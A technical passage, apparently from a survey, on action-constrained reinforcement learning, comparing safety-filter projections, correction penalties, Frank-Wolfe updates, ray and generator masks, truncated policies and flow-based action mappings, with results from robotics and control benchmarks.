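|---|---|---|
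| Random policy with a state-value critic (A2C, PPO) | States and rewards | The proposed action and its log-probability |
| Deterministic policy (DDPG), projection in the environment | The proposed action, with the next proposed action in the target | The critic's slope at the proposed action |
| Deterministic policy (DDPG), projection in the policy | The executed action, with the projected next action in the target | The critic's slope at the executed action, times $M$ |
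| Q-learning | The executed action, with the best allowed next action in the target | No separate policy |

The safest practice is to store both the network's action and the projected action at every step. If the learning target contains a projected action, the program also needs the next state's action limits, or enough information to recompute them. Standard code may store only one action. Ordinary PPO, as Hamilton and colleagues describe it, records the observation, the network's action, the reward, the estimated value and the log-probability of the network's action. If the projected action replaces the network's action in this record, the stored log-probability belongs to a different action.

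Gadipudi and colleagues store both actions but train the critic and the policy only on the executed one. Their algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), uses a state value in the critic's target, so it does not have to project a next action for every stored step. This saves a good deal of computation, because each projection solves one optimization problem for the whole team, which takes 16.9 milliseconds for 20 robots. The policy learns by imitating executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. Because this is not a policy gradient, the rule about the proposed action's log-probability does not apply.

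With the filter removed, robots trained this way collided in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 98.3% for SAC. The two methods differ in the whole algorithm as well as the action used for learning, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed. When the researchers put 16 robots in the same area without further training, every episode had a collision under both methods. They attribute this to missing data, since the filter had kept the robots away from crowded near-collisions. Learning from the executed action removes the false credit for unsafe proposals but does not teach the policy about states it has never visited.

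### How a mismatch shows

As with a mask, the executed actions look correct even when the update is wrong, so the builder has to check for a mismatch in the data from steps where the filter intervened.

One test of a PPO implementation is whether the ratio between the new and old probabilities is 1 before the first update. Suppose the Gaussian policy proposes 1.75, the filter changes this to 1, and the program stores the executed action with the proposed action's log-probability. The recomputed ratio is then 0.69, although the policy has not changed, so the test fails. If the program instead uses the executed action for both probabilities, the ratio is 1 and the test passes despite the error. A second test detects this error by setting every advantage to 1 and averaging the gradient with respect to the mean over a large batch. The average should be close to zero, but in the example it would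 be close to −2.17.

When the critic takes the action as an input, the usual error is to train it on executed actions but compute its gradient at the proposed action. If the proposed action is outside the limits, no training data correct the critic there. If the critic's values rise towards a limit, they will probably keep rising beyond it, and the policy will propose ever more extreme actions while the executed ones barely change. Using the proposed action in the critic's target also makes the predicted returns too high. A growing distance between proposed and executed actions is a warning sign of this error, but proposals can also drift simply because many of them project to the same executed action (aliasing).

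A more specific test compares the critic's values for the two actions on each corrected step. In the environment version, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.48, 0.44) should have nearly the same value because they lead to the same outcome. A large gap means the critic has not learned what the filter does. In the policy version, the critic's value for (0.8, 0.6) is meaningless, and the builder should check that no part of the program uses it.

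## Penalties and altered updates that restore the lost gradient

With projection alone, the learning algorithm gets no information about how far a proposed action was outside the limits, but the filter computes this distance at every step. A reward penalty, an extra policy loss or a second critic can feed it back into training. The Frank-Wolfe method of Lin and colleagues instead leaves the projection's derivative out of the update and trains the network towards a better allowed action.

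### A penalty in the reward

When the projection is part of the environment, the simplest remedy is to subtract the squared length of the correction from the reward:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the proposed action, $a$ is the executed one and $w$ is a weight. In the safety layer's example, the filter changes (0.8, 0.6) to (0.48, 0.44), a correction of (0.32, 0.16). With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.128. The proposal (1.3, 0.85) leads to the same executed action, but its penalty is 0.84, so the agent's training signal now differs between the two proposals.

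The gradient of the penalty with respect to the proposal is $2w(\tilde a - a)$. The executed action also moves when the proposal does, but only along the boundary, at right angles to the correction, so this movement adds nothing to the gradient. In the example, the penalty pushes the proposal by (−0.64, −0.32), which is parallel to $g = (1, 0.5)$, the direction along which the projection erased the gradient.

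The critic learns the penalty together with the reward, so the new objective is the return minus the discounted sum of all future penalties. An action can therefore lose value because it leads to states where the filter intervenes.

A sufficiently flexible deterministic policy can still achieve the best return under the filter by proposing the best allowed action directly and incurring no penalty. But the penalty is not necessary for this. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. They prove that a policy trained to optimality behind this filter, without a penalty, matches the best safe policy as long as the same filter stays on. In practice, a penalty helps training find a good policy and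 makes that policy less dependent on the filter.

For a stochastic policy, the penalty changes which behaviour is best. Suppose an action has an upper limit of 1 and its value equals the executed action, so the best action to execute is 1. A Gaussian policy with its mean at 1 exceeds the limit half the time and is penalized each time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best mean is about 0.89 for a penalty weight of 2 and about 0.5 for a weight of 10.

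### The same distance as a policy loss

A reward penalty does not solve the problem when the projection is part of the policy. The critic's gradient still passes through the projection's derivative matrix $M$, which removes the direction the penalty would need. The builder can instead add the distance to the policy's own loss, as Chen and colleagues did in PROF:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, M\, \nabla_a Q(s,a) \;-\; w\, \nabla_\theta \lVert \mu_\theta(s) - P(\mu_\theta(s)) \rVert^2 \,\big]$$

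$P$ is the projection. The second term's gradient does not pass through the critic, and in the example it again pushes the proposal by (−0.64, −0.32). For a stochastic policy, the program applies the loss to the policy's mean.

This loss moves the proposal only as far as the boundary of the allowed set. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance, which shrinks from 0.36 to 0.29 and then to 0.23 but never reaches zero. While the proposal is outside the set, $M$ cancels any part of the critic's gradient that points straight inward. The loss is zero on the boundary and inside the set, so if the best action lies deeper inside, the proposal stops short of it. In a real network, a large step or an update from another state may carry the proposal across the boundary, and the critic's full gradient then applies.

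The loss also changes the objective differently from the reward penalty. It includes only the correction in the current state, so it does not penalize an action for leading to large corrections later.

### A critic for future corrections

Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, $Q_{\text{pen}}$, that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties. Its training target is

$$y = w\,\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 + \gamma\, Q_{\text{pen}}(s', \tilde a')$$

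where $\tilde a'$ is the policy's proposal in the next state. If the current penalty is 0.128, the predicted sum from the next state onward is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 0.578. The policy update subtracts the slope of this critic:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \big( M\, \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_{\tilde a} Q_{\text{pen}}(s, \tilde a) \big) \,\big]$$

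The penalty critic takes the proposed action as input, so its gradient does not pass through $M$. The objective is the same as with a reward penalty, but the projection remains part of the policy.

In an illustration on a single state, this update moved the action into the interior of the allowed set, while the distance loss left it on the boundary. The action probably crosses the boundary because the learned critic is smooth. Future corrections depend only on the executed action, so when a proposal is outside the set, an exact penalty critic would push it straight inward no harder than the distance loss does. A neural network rounds off the bend at the boundary, which leaves some slope there. Once the proposal is inside, the penalty critic can move it further in if that reduces later corrections.

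### Training towards a better allowed action

Lin and colleagues use the critic to construct a target for the policy. The Frank-Wolfe method, a standard way to optimize over a convex set, first finds the allowed action $c$ that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's slope:

$$c = \arg\max_{a' \in A(s)}\ \nabla_a Q(s,a)^\top a'$$

It then moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the executed action towards $c$, and the network takes one gradient step to bring its proposal closer to the result:

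$$a^{\text{ref}} = a + \alpha\,(c - a), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \mu_\theta(s) - a^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

Suppose the action must satisfy the safety layer's limit and have both components between 0 and 1, and the critic's slope at (0.48, 0.44) is (−1, −0.5). The furthest allowed action in that direction is (0, 0). With $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is (0.432, 0.396), and the loss pushes the original proposal by (−0.74, −0.41). If the proposal were already at (0.48, 0.44), the distance loss would be zero, but this loss would still push it inward by (−0.10, −0.09).

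The method adds no penalty to the reward and never differentiates the projection. It requires a convex set of allowed actions and solves two optimization problems for each state in a batch, one to project the proposal and one to find $c$. Lin and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and a separate action stored for each, the policy never gets worse and converges to a point where no allowed direction improves it. The proof does not cover neural networks. Without constraints, the neural version is equivalent to DDPG.

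In 2021, they compared it with three DDPG variants, using five random seeds. The reward penalty in these tests was the distance, not its square.

| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection only | Projection with reward penalty | Gradient through the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing bikes among five stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Routing network traffic | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
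| Two-joint arm | −4.8 | −11.2 | −8.7 | −7.3 |
| Running robot with a power limit | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

In the bike task, the gradient measured at the proposed action, before projection, was close to zero through most of training. The gradient at the executed action, after projection, was never close to zero, so the projection was removing it. On the running robot, the Frank-Wolfe agent's proposed actions broke the limit on 3% of steps, compared with more than 75% for PPO, TRPO and SAC with projection.

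Part of the method's advantage may come from a fault in the baselines. Lin and colleagues explain that the first two DDPG variants trained their critics on executed actions but evaluated the critics' gradients mostly at forbidden proposed actions. Independent benchmarks are therefore a better guide to how the method ranks.

### Four tasks with and without the remedies

Markgraf and colleagues compared the reward penalty, the distance loss and the penalty critic on four simulated tasks. The agent balances a pendulum, keeps a quadrotor hovering, steers a point robot around an obstacle to a goal, or runs a building's battery and heat pump to keep electricity costs low and the room close to a set temperature.

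They used A2C, which trains a stochastic policy, and TD3, a refinement of DDPG with two critics that trains a deterministic one. They tuned each algorithm's settings without a filter and kept them fixed. For every remedy, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, with seven training runs each, and tested every trained policy on ten random seeds. The table gives TD3's mean return for the best weight, which is in brackets. Returns closer to zero are better.

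| Task | Environment version | With reward penalty | Policy version | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 (0.1) | −10.5 | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 (2) | −66.3 | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 (0.5) | −51.3 | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 (0.1) | −26.5 | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |

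Without a remedy, the policy version did much worse on every task except the pendulum. Several of its runs on the other three tasks never converged, and the averages include them. Both the distance loss and the penalty critic reduced this problem and improved the return on all four tasks.

The penalty critic did better than the distance loss on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where good actions often lie well inside the limits. The distance loss did better in navigation, where the shortest route passes close to an obstacle and the best allowed action is usually on the boundary, so stopping there does no harm.

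The reward penalty clearly helped only on the quadrotor. On the pendulum, the unpenalized agent needed only about one correction in 100 episodes by the end of training, so there were few corrections for a penalty to prevent. A penalty weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the energy task, weights of 1 and 2 eliminated corrections, but the returns of −23.1 and −20.9 were worse than without a penalty. The agent stayed within the limits but did worse on cost or comfort.

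These comparisons somewhat favour the remedies, because each was tuned over four weights while the plain versions had only one setting. The standard deviations range from about 5 to 23, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. In the paper's significance tests, the better of the two policy-version remedies always matched or beat the reward penalty.

With A2C, the two plain versions are identical, and so in theory are the reward penalty and the penalty critic.

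| Task | No remedy | Reward penalty | Distance loss on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 (0.5) | −7.1 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 (1) | −58.6 (0.5) |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 (0.1) | −24.8 (0.1) |
| Energy | −14.1 | −13.4 (2) | – |

The last cell is empty because its published figures match TD3's exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. On the pendulum, the distance loss worked at every weight, with returns between −7.1 and −8.0, while the return with the reward penalty fell to −156 at a weight of 2. In navigation, every remedy made A2C worse, and a reward penalty of weight 2 gave a return of −56.1. This fits the Gaussian example, in which noise around a good action near the limit incurs large penalties.

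Putting the projection inside the policy also takes far more computing time than putting it in the environment. Training for 10,000 steps took about 3.6 times as long in navigation, 6 times as long on the pendulum and 12 times as long on the quadrotor and energy tasks. Most of the extra time goes into differentiating the projection with cvxpylayers, so the newer optimization layers may narrow the gap. The remedies added little computing time. Markgraf and colleagues consider the plain environment version a strong starting point, especially where a good weight is hard to find, and suggest the improved policy version when its higher return justifies the extra computation.

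### Correction penalties on real robots

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested the reward penalty on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. Their filter checks whether the drone can still reach a known safe set of states within a fixed number of steps. If it can't, the filter makes the smallest change to the input that makes the set reachable again. They trained PPO with the filter on, penalized the squared correction, and started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan.

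In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it | Rate of change of the inputs, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
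| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

The policies trained with weights of 0.1 and 1 depend on the filter. Their returns with the filter on are indistinguishable from those of the policy trained with a weight of 10, but they can hardly fly the course without it. A higher weight removes this dependence and also smooths the flight by reducing *chattering*, the oscillation that occurs when the policy pushes against the limit and the filter pushes back. But even the policies trained with high weights broke the limits when the filter was off.

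On the real drone, with the filter always on, policies trained with penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 averaged returns of 314, 316 and 306 out of a possible 375 over five flights each. A policy trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 264. One trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking the limits averaged 312, so the filtered policies' advantage over this baseline was small. The filtered policies also differed from the baselines in their starting states, so these flights do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

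*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and de Sa, 2025) aims to remove the filter after training. It combines filtered training with a reward based on control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a system may approach a limit. The paper reports that a humanoid robot operated safely without the filter.

*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a penalty is of limited use if the policy's input omits what the filter is reacting to. For example, a ball might be just to the left or right of a robot's reaching hand. If the policy's input is the same in both cases, it proposes the same movement, and a penalty cannot teach it which way to turn. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues therefore added the nearest constraint to the policy's input in the form the filter uses, including which changes to the action would move the robot away from that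 constraint.

They fine-tuned two existing networks that make a humanoid follow a reference motion. The table gives simulation results for one of them, TWIST2, with the filter on during training and testing.

| Fine-tuning | Time in violation | Size of corrections (radians) | Tracking error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 19.3% | 0.458 | 3.8 |
| Filter and penalties | 15.5% | 0.343 | 5.5 |
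| Filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 0.251 | 3.5 |
| All three | 1.7% | 0.188 | 4.3 |

The penalties alone helped less than the information alone and made the robot follow its reference less accurately. The methods ranked in the same order on the second network, SONIC, but the differences were smaller, with time in violation falling from 14.2% to 11.3%. When a physical robot reached near a basketball, operators had to stop five of ten trials with a TWIST2 policy trained without the filter, because the robot thrashed violently, and none of ten with the full method.

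Mohnot and colleagues also changed the form of the penalty to $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2} - 1$, where $d$ is the size of the correction, weighted by its effect on the robot's motion and footing. The penalty never falls below −1, so one large correction cannot dominate the reward, but it hardly distinguishes between corrections much larger than $\sigma$. Their filter can relax a constraint it cannot meet, so they also penalized the slack, the amount by which the constraint is relaxed. Otherwise, a worse proposal that increased the slack but left the correction unchanged would receive no larger penalty.

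### Reading the corrections during training

A training log should record both the share of steps on which the filter changes the action and the average size of those changes, because one can change without the other. On the quadrotor, the distance loss with a weight of 2 raised TD3's return from −66.3 to −49.3, but the number of corrections per episode fell only from 200 to 193. The proposed actions may have moved close to the boundary but stayed just outside it, which would make the corrections smaller but not much less frequent.

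Exploration noise also raises the correction rate, even when the policy's mean action needs no correction. Logging the correction to the mean action as well separates the policy's errors from corrections caused by noise.

A lower correction rate is an improvement only if the return doesn't get worse. In the energy task, the reward penalty reduced corrections to zero but made the return worse, which is a sign that the weight is too high. An excessive weight can also increase corrections. In navigation with A2C, corrections rose from 57 to 100 per episode as the weight of the reward penalty rose from zero to 1. One possible reason is that squaring makes the penalty for small corrections tiny, so an agent that stays beside an obstacle and is corrected slightly at every step receives little penalty.

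Corrections can also grow larger while the rate and the return stay level, so their size may be the only warning of aliasing or of a mismatch in the update. If large corrections are rare, the states in which they occur are worth inspecting, because those states may share an obstacle or a limit that is missing from the policy's input.

A policy can perform well even if the filter corrects it often. In navigation, A2C without any remedy had the best return, although the filter corrected it 57 times per episode. Reliance on corrections becomes a problem if the policy would stop working when the filter intervenes differently, for example after an engineer tightens a limit. The most direct test is to run the trained policy in a simulator with and without the filter and compare the return and the number of violations. A large drop in return without the filter, like the fall from 212.6 to 11.2 on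 the simulated drone, means that the policy relies on the filter for part of its performance.

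## Mapping or sampling actions inside the allowed set instead of projecting

Projection loses part of the gradient because it sends many proposed actions to the same point on the boundary. A program can instead apply a function that maps every network output into the allowed set, or sample only from the part of the policy's distribution inside that set.

Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the allowed set is [0, 0.5] and the network proposes 0.8. Projection changes this to 0.5.

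### Moving or shrinking along a ray

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that start from a point $c$ inside the allowed set. One of them, *alpha-projection*, leaves an allowed proposal unchanged and moves a forbidden one straight toward $c$ until it reaches the set. With $c = 0.25$, the proposal stops at 0.5, as it does with projection.

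The two methods differ when an action has several components. For linear limits $G a \le h$ and the direction $d = \tilde a - c$, the boundary lies at $c + t\,d$, where

$$t = \min_{i:\ G_i d > 0} \frac{h_i - G_i c}{G_i d}$$

Under the earlier limits $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ and $a_1 \le 0.7$, projection sends both (1.4, 0.6) and (2, 0.5) to the corner (0.7, 0.3). With $c = (0, 0)$, alpha-projection also sends (1.4, 0.6) to the corner. For (2, 0.5), the two limits cap the scaling factor at 1/2.5 = 0.4 and 0.7/2 = 0.35, so the executed action is 0.35 × (2, 0.5) = (0.7, 0.175).

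Some aliasing remains, because (2.8, 1.2) lies on the same ray as (1.4, 0.6) and maps to the same corner. The executed action also stays on the boundary while the proposal is outside the allowed set, so a critic gradient that points straight inward still disappears.

*Radial squashing*, which Kasaura and colleagues proposed, shrinks every action towards $c$:

$$a = c + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert \tilde a - c \rVert}{\lVert b - c \rVert}\right)(b - c)$$

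Here $b$ is the point where the ray leaves the allowed set. In the example, the proposal is 0.55 from $c$ and the boundary is 0.25 away, so the result is 0.25 + 0.25 × tanh(2.2) ≈ 0.494. Tanh keeps rising but never reaches 1, so different proposals always give different actions. But its slope falls to 0.048 at a proposal of 0.8 and to about three in a million at 2, so a network whose outputs lie far outside the set still learns slowly.

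The *ray mask*, which Stolz and colleagues introduced in 2024, scales each action by a ratio of two distances, both measured from $c$ along the ray:

$$a = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{allowed}}}{\lambda_{\text{full}}}\,(\tilde a - c)$$

Measured from $c$, the edge of the allowed set is 0.25 away and the edge of the full range is 0.75 away, so the mask scales the proposal's distance of 0.55 by a third, and the executed action is 0.25 + 0.55/3 ≈ 0.433. The slope of the mapping is 1/3 above $c$ and 1/5 below it. A proposal of 1 maps to 0.5, the edge of the allowed set, so the full range maps onto the whole allowed set.

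Radial squashing and the ray mask also change actions that were already allowed. Squashing turns a proposal of 0.4 into 0.384, and the ray mask turns it into 0.3. The network can learn to compensate, but its outputs can then be interpreted only together with the mapping. If the allowed set widened to [0, 1], the ray mask would leave 0.8 unchanged, so the same output would produce a much larger action.

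### Probabilities after the mapping

Where a one-to-one mapping such as the ray mask shrinks distances to a third, the probability density triples, which adds $\log 3$ to the log-probability. This term does not depend on the network's weights, so the policy gradient is the same as for the proposed action, as Stolz and colleagues proved. As with projection, PPO can therefore use the proposed action's log-probability whether the mask is part of the policy or the environment.

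SAC also rewards the entropy of the executed actions, so it needs their density. With radial squashing, the same rule gives this density. Alpha-projection concentrates probability on the boundary, so Kasaura and colleagues computed a separate density there and added its entropy to that of the interior. They describe the relative weight of the two entropies as arbitrary. In their benchmark, alpha-projection and radial squashing were competitive with optimization layers and took much less computing time.

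### Crowding in long, thin sets

A ray mapping can cover the allowed set very unevenly. Suppose both action components range from −1 to 1, but the first must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 and the second between −0.1 and 0.1. The ray mask sends (1, 1) to (0.1, 0.1), close to the middle of the long side. The two triangles between the center and the short ends make up half of the allowed area, but if proposals are spread evenly over the square, only 10% of them land there, so the agent will seldom try a large first component.

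*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by changing the direction of each ray before scaling it. The method approximates both sets by ellipsoids and multiplies the direction by a matrix that turns one ellipsoid into the other. In the example, the matrix scales the first component by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, so (1, 1) goes to the corner (0.5, 0.1) and the coverage is even. The method is only a heuristic for irregular shapes.

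Their mapping is one-to-one and uses a separate center for each set. In the one-dimensional example, it measures the proposal from 0, the middle of the full range, and gives 0.45. They tested it in simulated table tennis, where the network chose targets for a controller that planned the movements of an eight-joint robot arm. Their method learned faster and performed better than earlier combinations of reinforcement learning and predictive control.

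### Choosing a point in a hypercube

The *generator mask*, also from Stolz and colleagues' 2024 paper, requires the allowed set to be a *zonotope*, a shape made by adding line segments called generators to a center:

$$A(s) = \{\, c + B z \ :\ -1 \le z_i \le 1 \,\}$$

The network outputs a point $z$ in a hypercube, and the program computes $c + Bz$, where $c$ is the center of the allowed set and each column of $B is one generator. This doesn't require searching for a boundary. For the set [0, 0.5], the center and the single generator are both 0.25, so an output of 0.8 gives 0.45.

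The network has a fixed number of outputs, so every state needs the same number of generators, although their lengths and directions can change. With more generators than action components, the mapping is no longer one-to-one. If two generators of 0.15 and 0.10 describe the same interval, the outputs (0, 0.5) and (1, −1) both give the action 0.3.

The ray and generator masks work only if the network's output is bounded. If a Gaussian policy draws 1.4, the generator mask gives 0.6, which is forbidden, and the ray mask does the same with a draw of 1.3. So the program has to clip the output or apply tanh first. Clipping brings back some aliasing at the ends of the range, while tanh keeps different outputs distinct.

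| Method | Executed action for 0.8 | Executed action for 0.4 | One-to-one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| Alpha-projection | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| Radial squashing | 0.494 | 0.384 | Yes |
| Ray mask | 0.433 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Generator mask | 0.45 | 0.35 | Only if $B$ is square and invertible |

When the allowed set is an interval, the ray and generator masks agree if the interval has the same midpoint as the full range. Otherwise they can differ, as the table shows, although Stolz and colleagues describe them as equivalent for intervals.

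### Cutting off the policy's distribution

*Truncation* is the continuous counterpart of masking a softmax. It sets the policy's density to zero outside the allowed set and rescales the rest:

$$\pi'_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{Z_\theta(s)} \ \text{ for } a \in A(s), \qquad Z_\theta(s) = \int_{A(s)} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, da$$

A Gaussian policy with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives the interval [0, 0.5] a probability of $Z = 0.22$. Truncating the policy to this interval multiplies the density there by about 4.6 but does not move any action, so a draw of 0.4 remains 0.4.

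The correct gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta - \nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta$. In 2024, Stolz and colleagues left out the second term because they could not compute it for zonotopes. Omitting it is the same error as sampling with a discrete mask but computing the update without the mask. In the example, when every action returns 1, the average update to the mean should be zero, but without the second term it is −2.03.

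They drew samples with a random walk called *hit-and-run*. Each step picks a random direction from the current point, truncates the distribution along that line at the boundary of the allowed set, and draws the next point from the truncated distribution. They ran $N^3$ steps per action, where $N$ is the number of action components, which is 216 steps for a robot with six joints.

### Results on four tasks in 2024

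Stolz and colleagues compared their three masks with ordinary PPO and with a method that replaces disallowed actions with random allowed ones. They tuned each method's settings separately and trained it with ten random seeds. The four tasks were reaching a goal behind an obstacle, stabilizing a quadrotor in two dimensions, stabilizing one in three dimensions, and controlling Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot with a limit on its combined joint torques. The table gives the average return after training.

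| Method | Obstacle task | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Truncation | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | – |

The masks clearly beat replacement in the obstacle task and on Walker2D, but not on the quadrotors. Replacement may have done badly in the obstacle task because its agents ran without exploration noise during testing, as they often reached the goal during training.

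Ordinary PPO scored low on Walker2D because an episode ended as soon as an action exceeded the torque limit, which more than 92% of random actions do. Without the limit, PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions would have been allowed. The ray mask's result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 993.

The generator mask needed 36 generators to approximate the round torque limit, so its network had 36 outputs instead of six. The researchers suspect that the extra outputs hurt performance, because the generator mask compared more favorably with the ray mask in early tests with 12 generators.

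On Walker2D, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as ordinary PPO, and training with the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. The researchers left out truncation because training with it would have taken about 170 times as long, or 60 hours instead of 21 minutes.

### Better estimates and faster sampling

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, returned to the missing term. If the allowed set is a box and the policy draws each component independently, exact formulas give $Z$, the log-probability and the entropy. In the example, the entropy is −0.74, whereas the untruncated Gaussian has an entropy of 0.73. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.)

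For other convex sets, they estimate $Z$ from the largest box that fits inside the set and the smallest box around it. The true value lies between the values for the two boxes. In two dimensions, their combined estimate gives the inner box a weight of 3/4 and the outer box 1/4. For a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the inner box has an area of 0.25 and the outer box has an area of 1, so the combined estimate is 0.44, close to the true area of 0.5. In tests on random shapes with two to six dimensions, the combined estimate had the lowest median error throughout.

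To speed up sampling, the program first draws from the ordinary policy up to 100 times and keeps the first allowed action, a method called *rejection sampling*. It starts the random walk only if all 100 draws fail. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the example policy needs between four and five draws on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about one draw in 740 is allowed, so the program would fall back on the random walk 87% of the time.

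SAC also has to differentiate through the sampled action. For a box, an exact formula turns a uniform random number into an allowed action, and its derivative is correct. For other convex sets, Stolz and colleagues write the action as the mean plus scaled noise and hold the noise fixed when differentiating. This derivative is biased because the noise values that lead to allowed actions change with the mean. In the example, raising the mean by 0.01 raises the average executed action by only about 0.0008, while the derivative gives an increase of 0.01.

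They trained PPO and SAC ten times each on a quadrotor and on obstacle tasks in two and three dimensions. In the obstacle tasks, agents that used the untruncated probabilities and entropy struggled or failed to learn, while agents that used the new estimates did much better. On the quadrotor, the exact formulas for boxes gave the highest return with PPO. But for more general sets, PPO did slightly better with the untruncated values than with the estimates.

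The outer box gave the least accurate estimate of $Z$ in more than two dimensions, but it often led to the best policies. The researchers think it avoids numerical problems when $Z$ is close to zero.

Truncation can also handle an allowed set made of several separate boxes. The published entropy formula for this case adds the entropies of the boxes without weighting each by the box's probability, although the formula's derivation requires this weighting. For two equally likely boxes, each with an entropy of −2.30, the formula gives −3.91 instead of −1.61.

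When the agent stops exploring, it usually executes the most probable action. For a truncated Gaussian, this is the allowed action closest to the mean of the untruncated Gaussian, with distances scaled by the policy's spread. Finding that action is a projection, so a truncated policy may still need one when deployed.

### Training the policy so that rejection sampling works

Rejection sampling needs only a test of whether an action is allowed, but it can run for a very long time if the policy rarely proposes an allowed action. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) makes acceptance part of the learning task by treating each rejected proposal as a step that leaves the state unchanged and incurs a penalty. The method stores these steps in a separate replay buffer, and SAC learns from both this buffer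 and the one for accepted actions.

The best policy provably stays the same if rewards are never negative and every state has an allowed action. An agent that keeps proposing a forbidden action receives the penalty forever, so any allowed action is better. With negative rewards, an agent might prefer to remain where it is, so the designer has to shift the rewards first. Training one policy that takes the penalty's weight as an input avoids the need to tune that weight.

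After training, 98% to 100% of proposed actions were allowed on three robot tasks and 94% in a network-routing task. On two other robot tasks and two bike-sharing tasks, 72% to 80% were allowed. A projection corrected the remaining proposals during testing. Because the program rarely needed this correction, a million decisions for a two-joint arm took 45 seconds, compared with 67 to 303 seconds for four other methods.

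### Learning the mapping with a flow model

A *normalizing flow* is a neural network made of invertible steps. Each step leaves some components of a vector unchanged and shifts and scales the others by amounts that depend on the unchanged components and the state. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) trains a flow to turn points in a hypercube into allowed actions, then freezes it and places it after the policy network. If the hypercube is [-1, 1] and the allowed set is [0, 0.5], an ideal flow that covers the set evenly would turn 0.8 into 0.45.

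A trained flow only approximates the allowed set. It can produce forbidden actions, or it can leave out allowed ones, which the policy then cannot choose. On five tasks, between 85.6% and 99.98% of the flow's outputs were allowed, and it could produce between 78% and 98% of the allowed actions. When an output is forbidden, the program projects it onto the allowed set, so the guarantee that every action is allowed still comes from the projection. Training was two to three times as fast as with the Frank-Wolfe method.

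To train the flow, the researchers first needed up to a million examples of allowed actions. Random draws were allowed less than 5% of the time on the two tasks for which they report a figure, so they used more elaborate sampling methods. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed this step by training the flow $f$ to minimize

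$$1000 \times \text{violation}\big(f(z, s)\big) - \log \lvert \det J_f(z, s) \rvert$$

The violation is the amount by which an action exceeds the limits, so an output of 0.6 with a limit of 0.5 has a violation of 0.1, which adds 100 to the loss. The determinant of the derivative matrix $J_f$ measures how much the flow stretches space, so the second term rewards the flow for spreading over the whole allowed set.

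On a two-joint arm with a nonconvex limit, SAC with this flow produced forbidden actions on 0.01% of training steps, compared with 24.8% for the 2024 flow and more than 95% for three projection methods. With a simple circular limit, the 2024 flow did better, at 0.03% compared with 1.7% for this flow.

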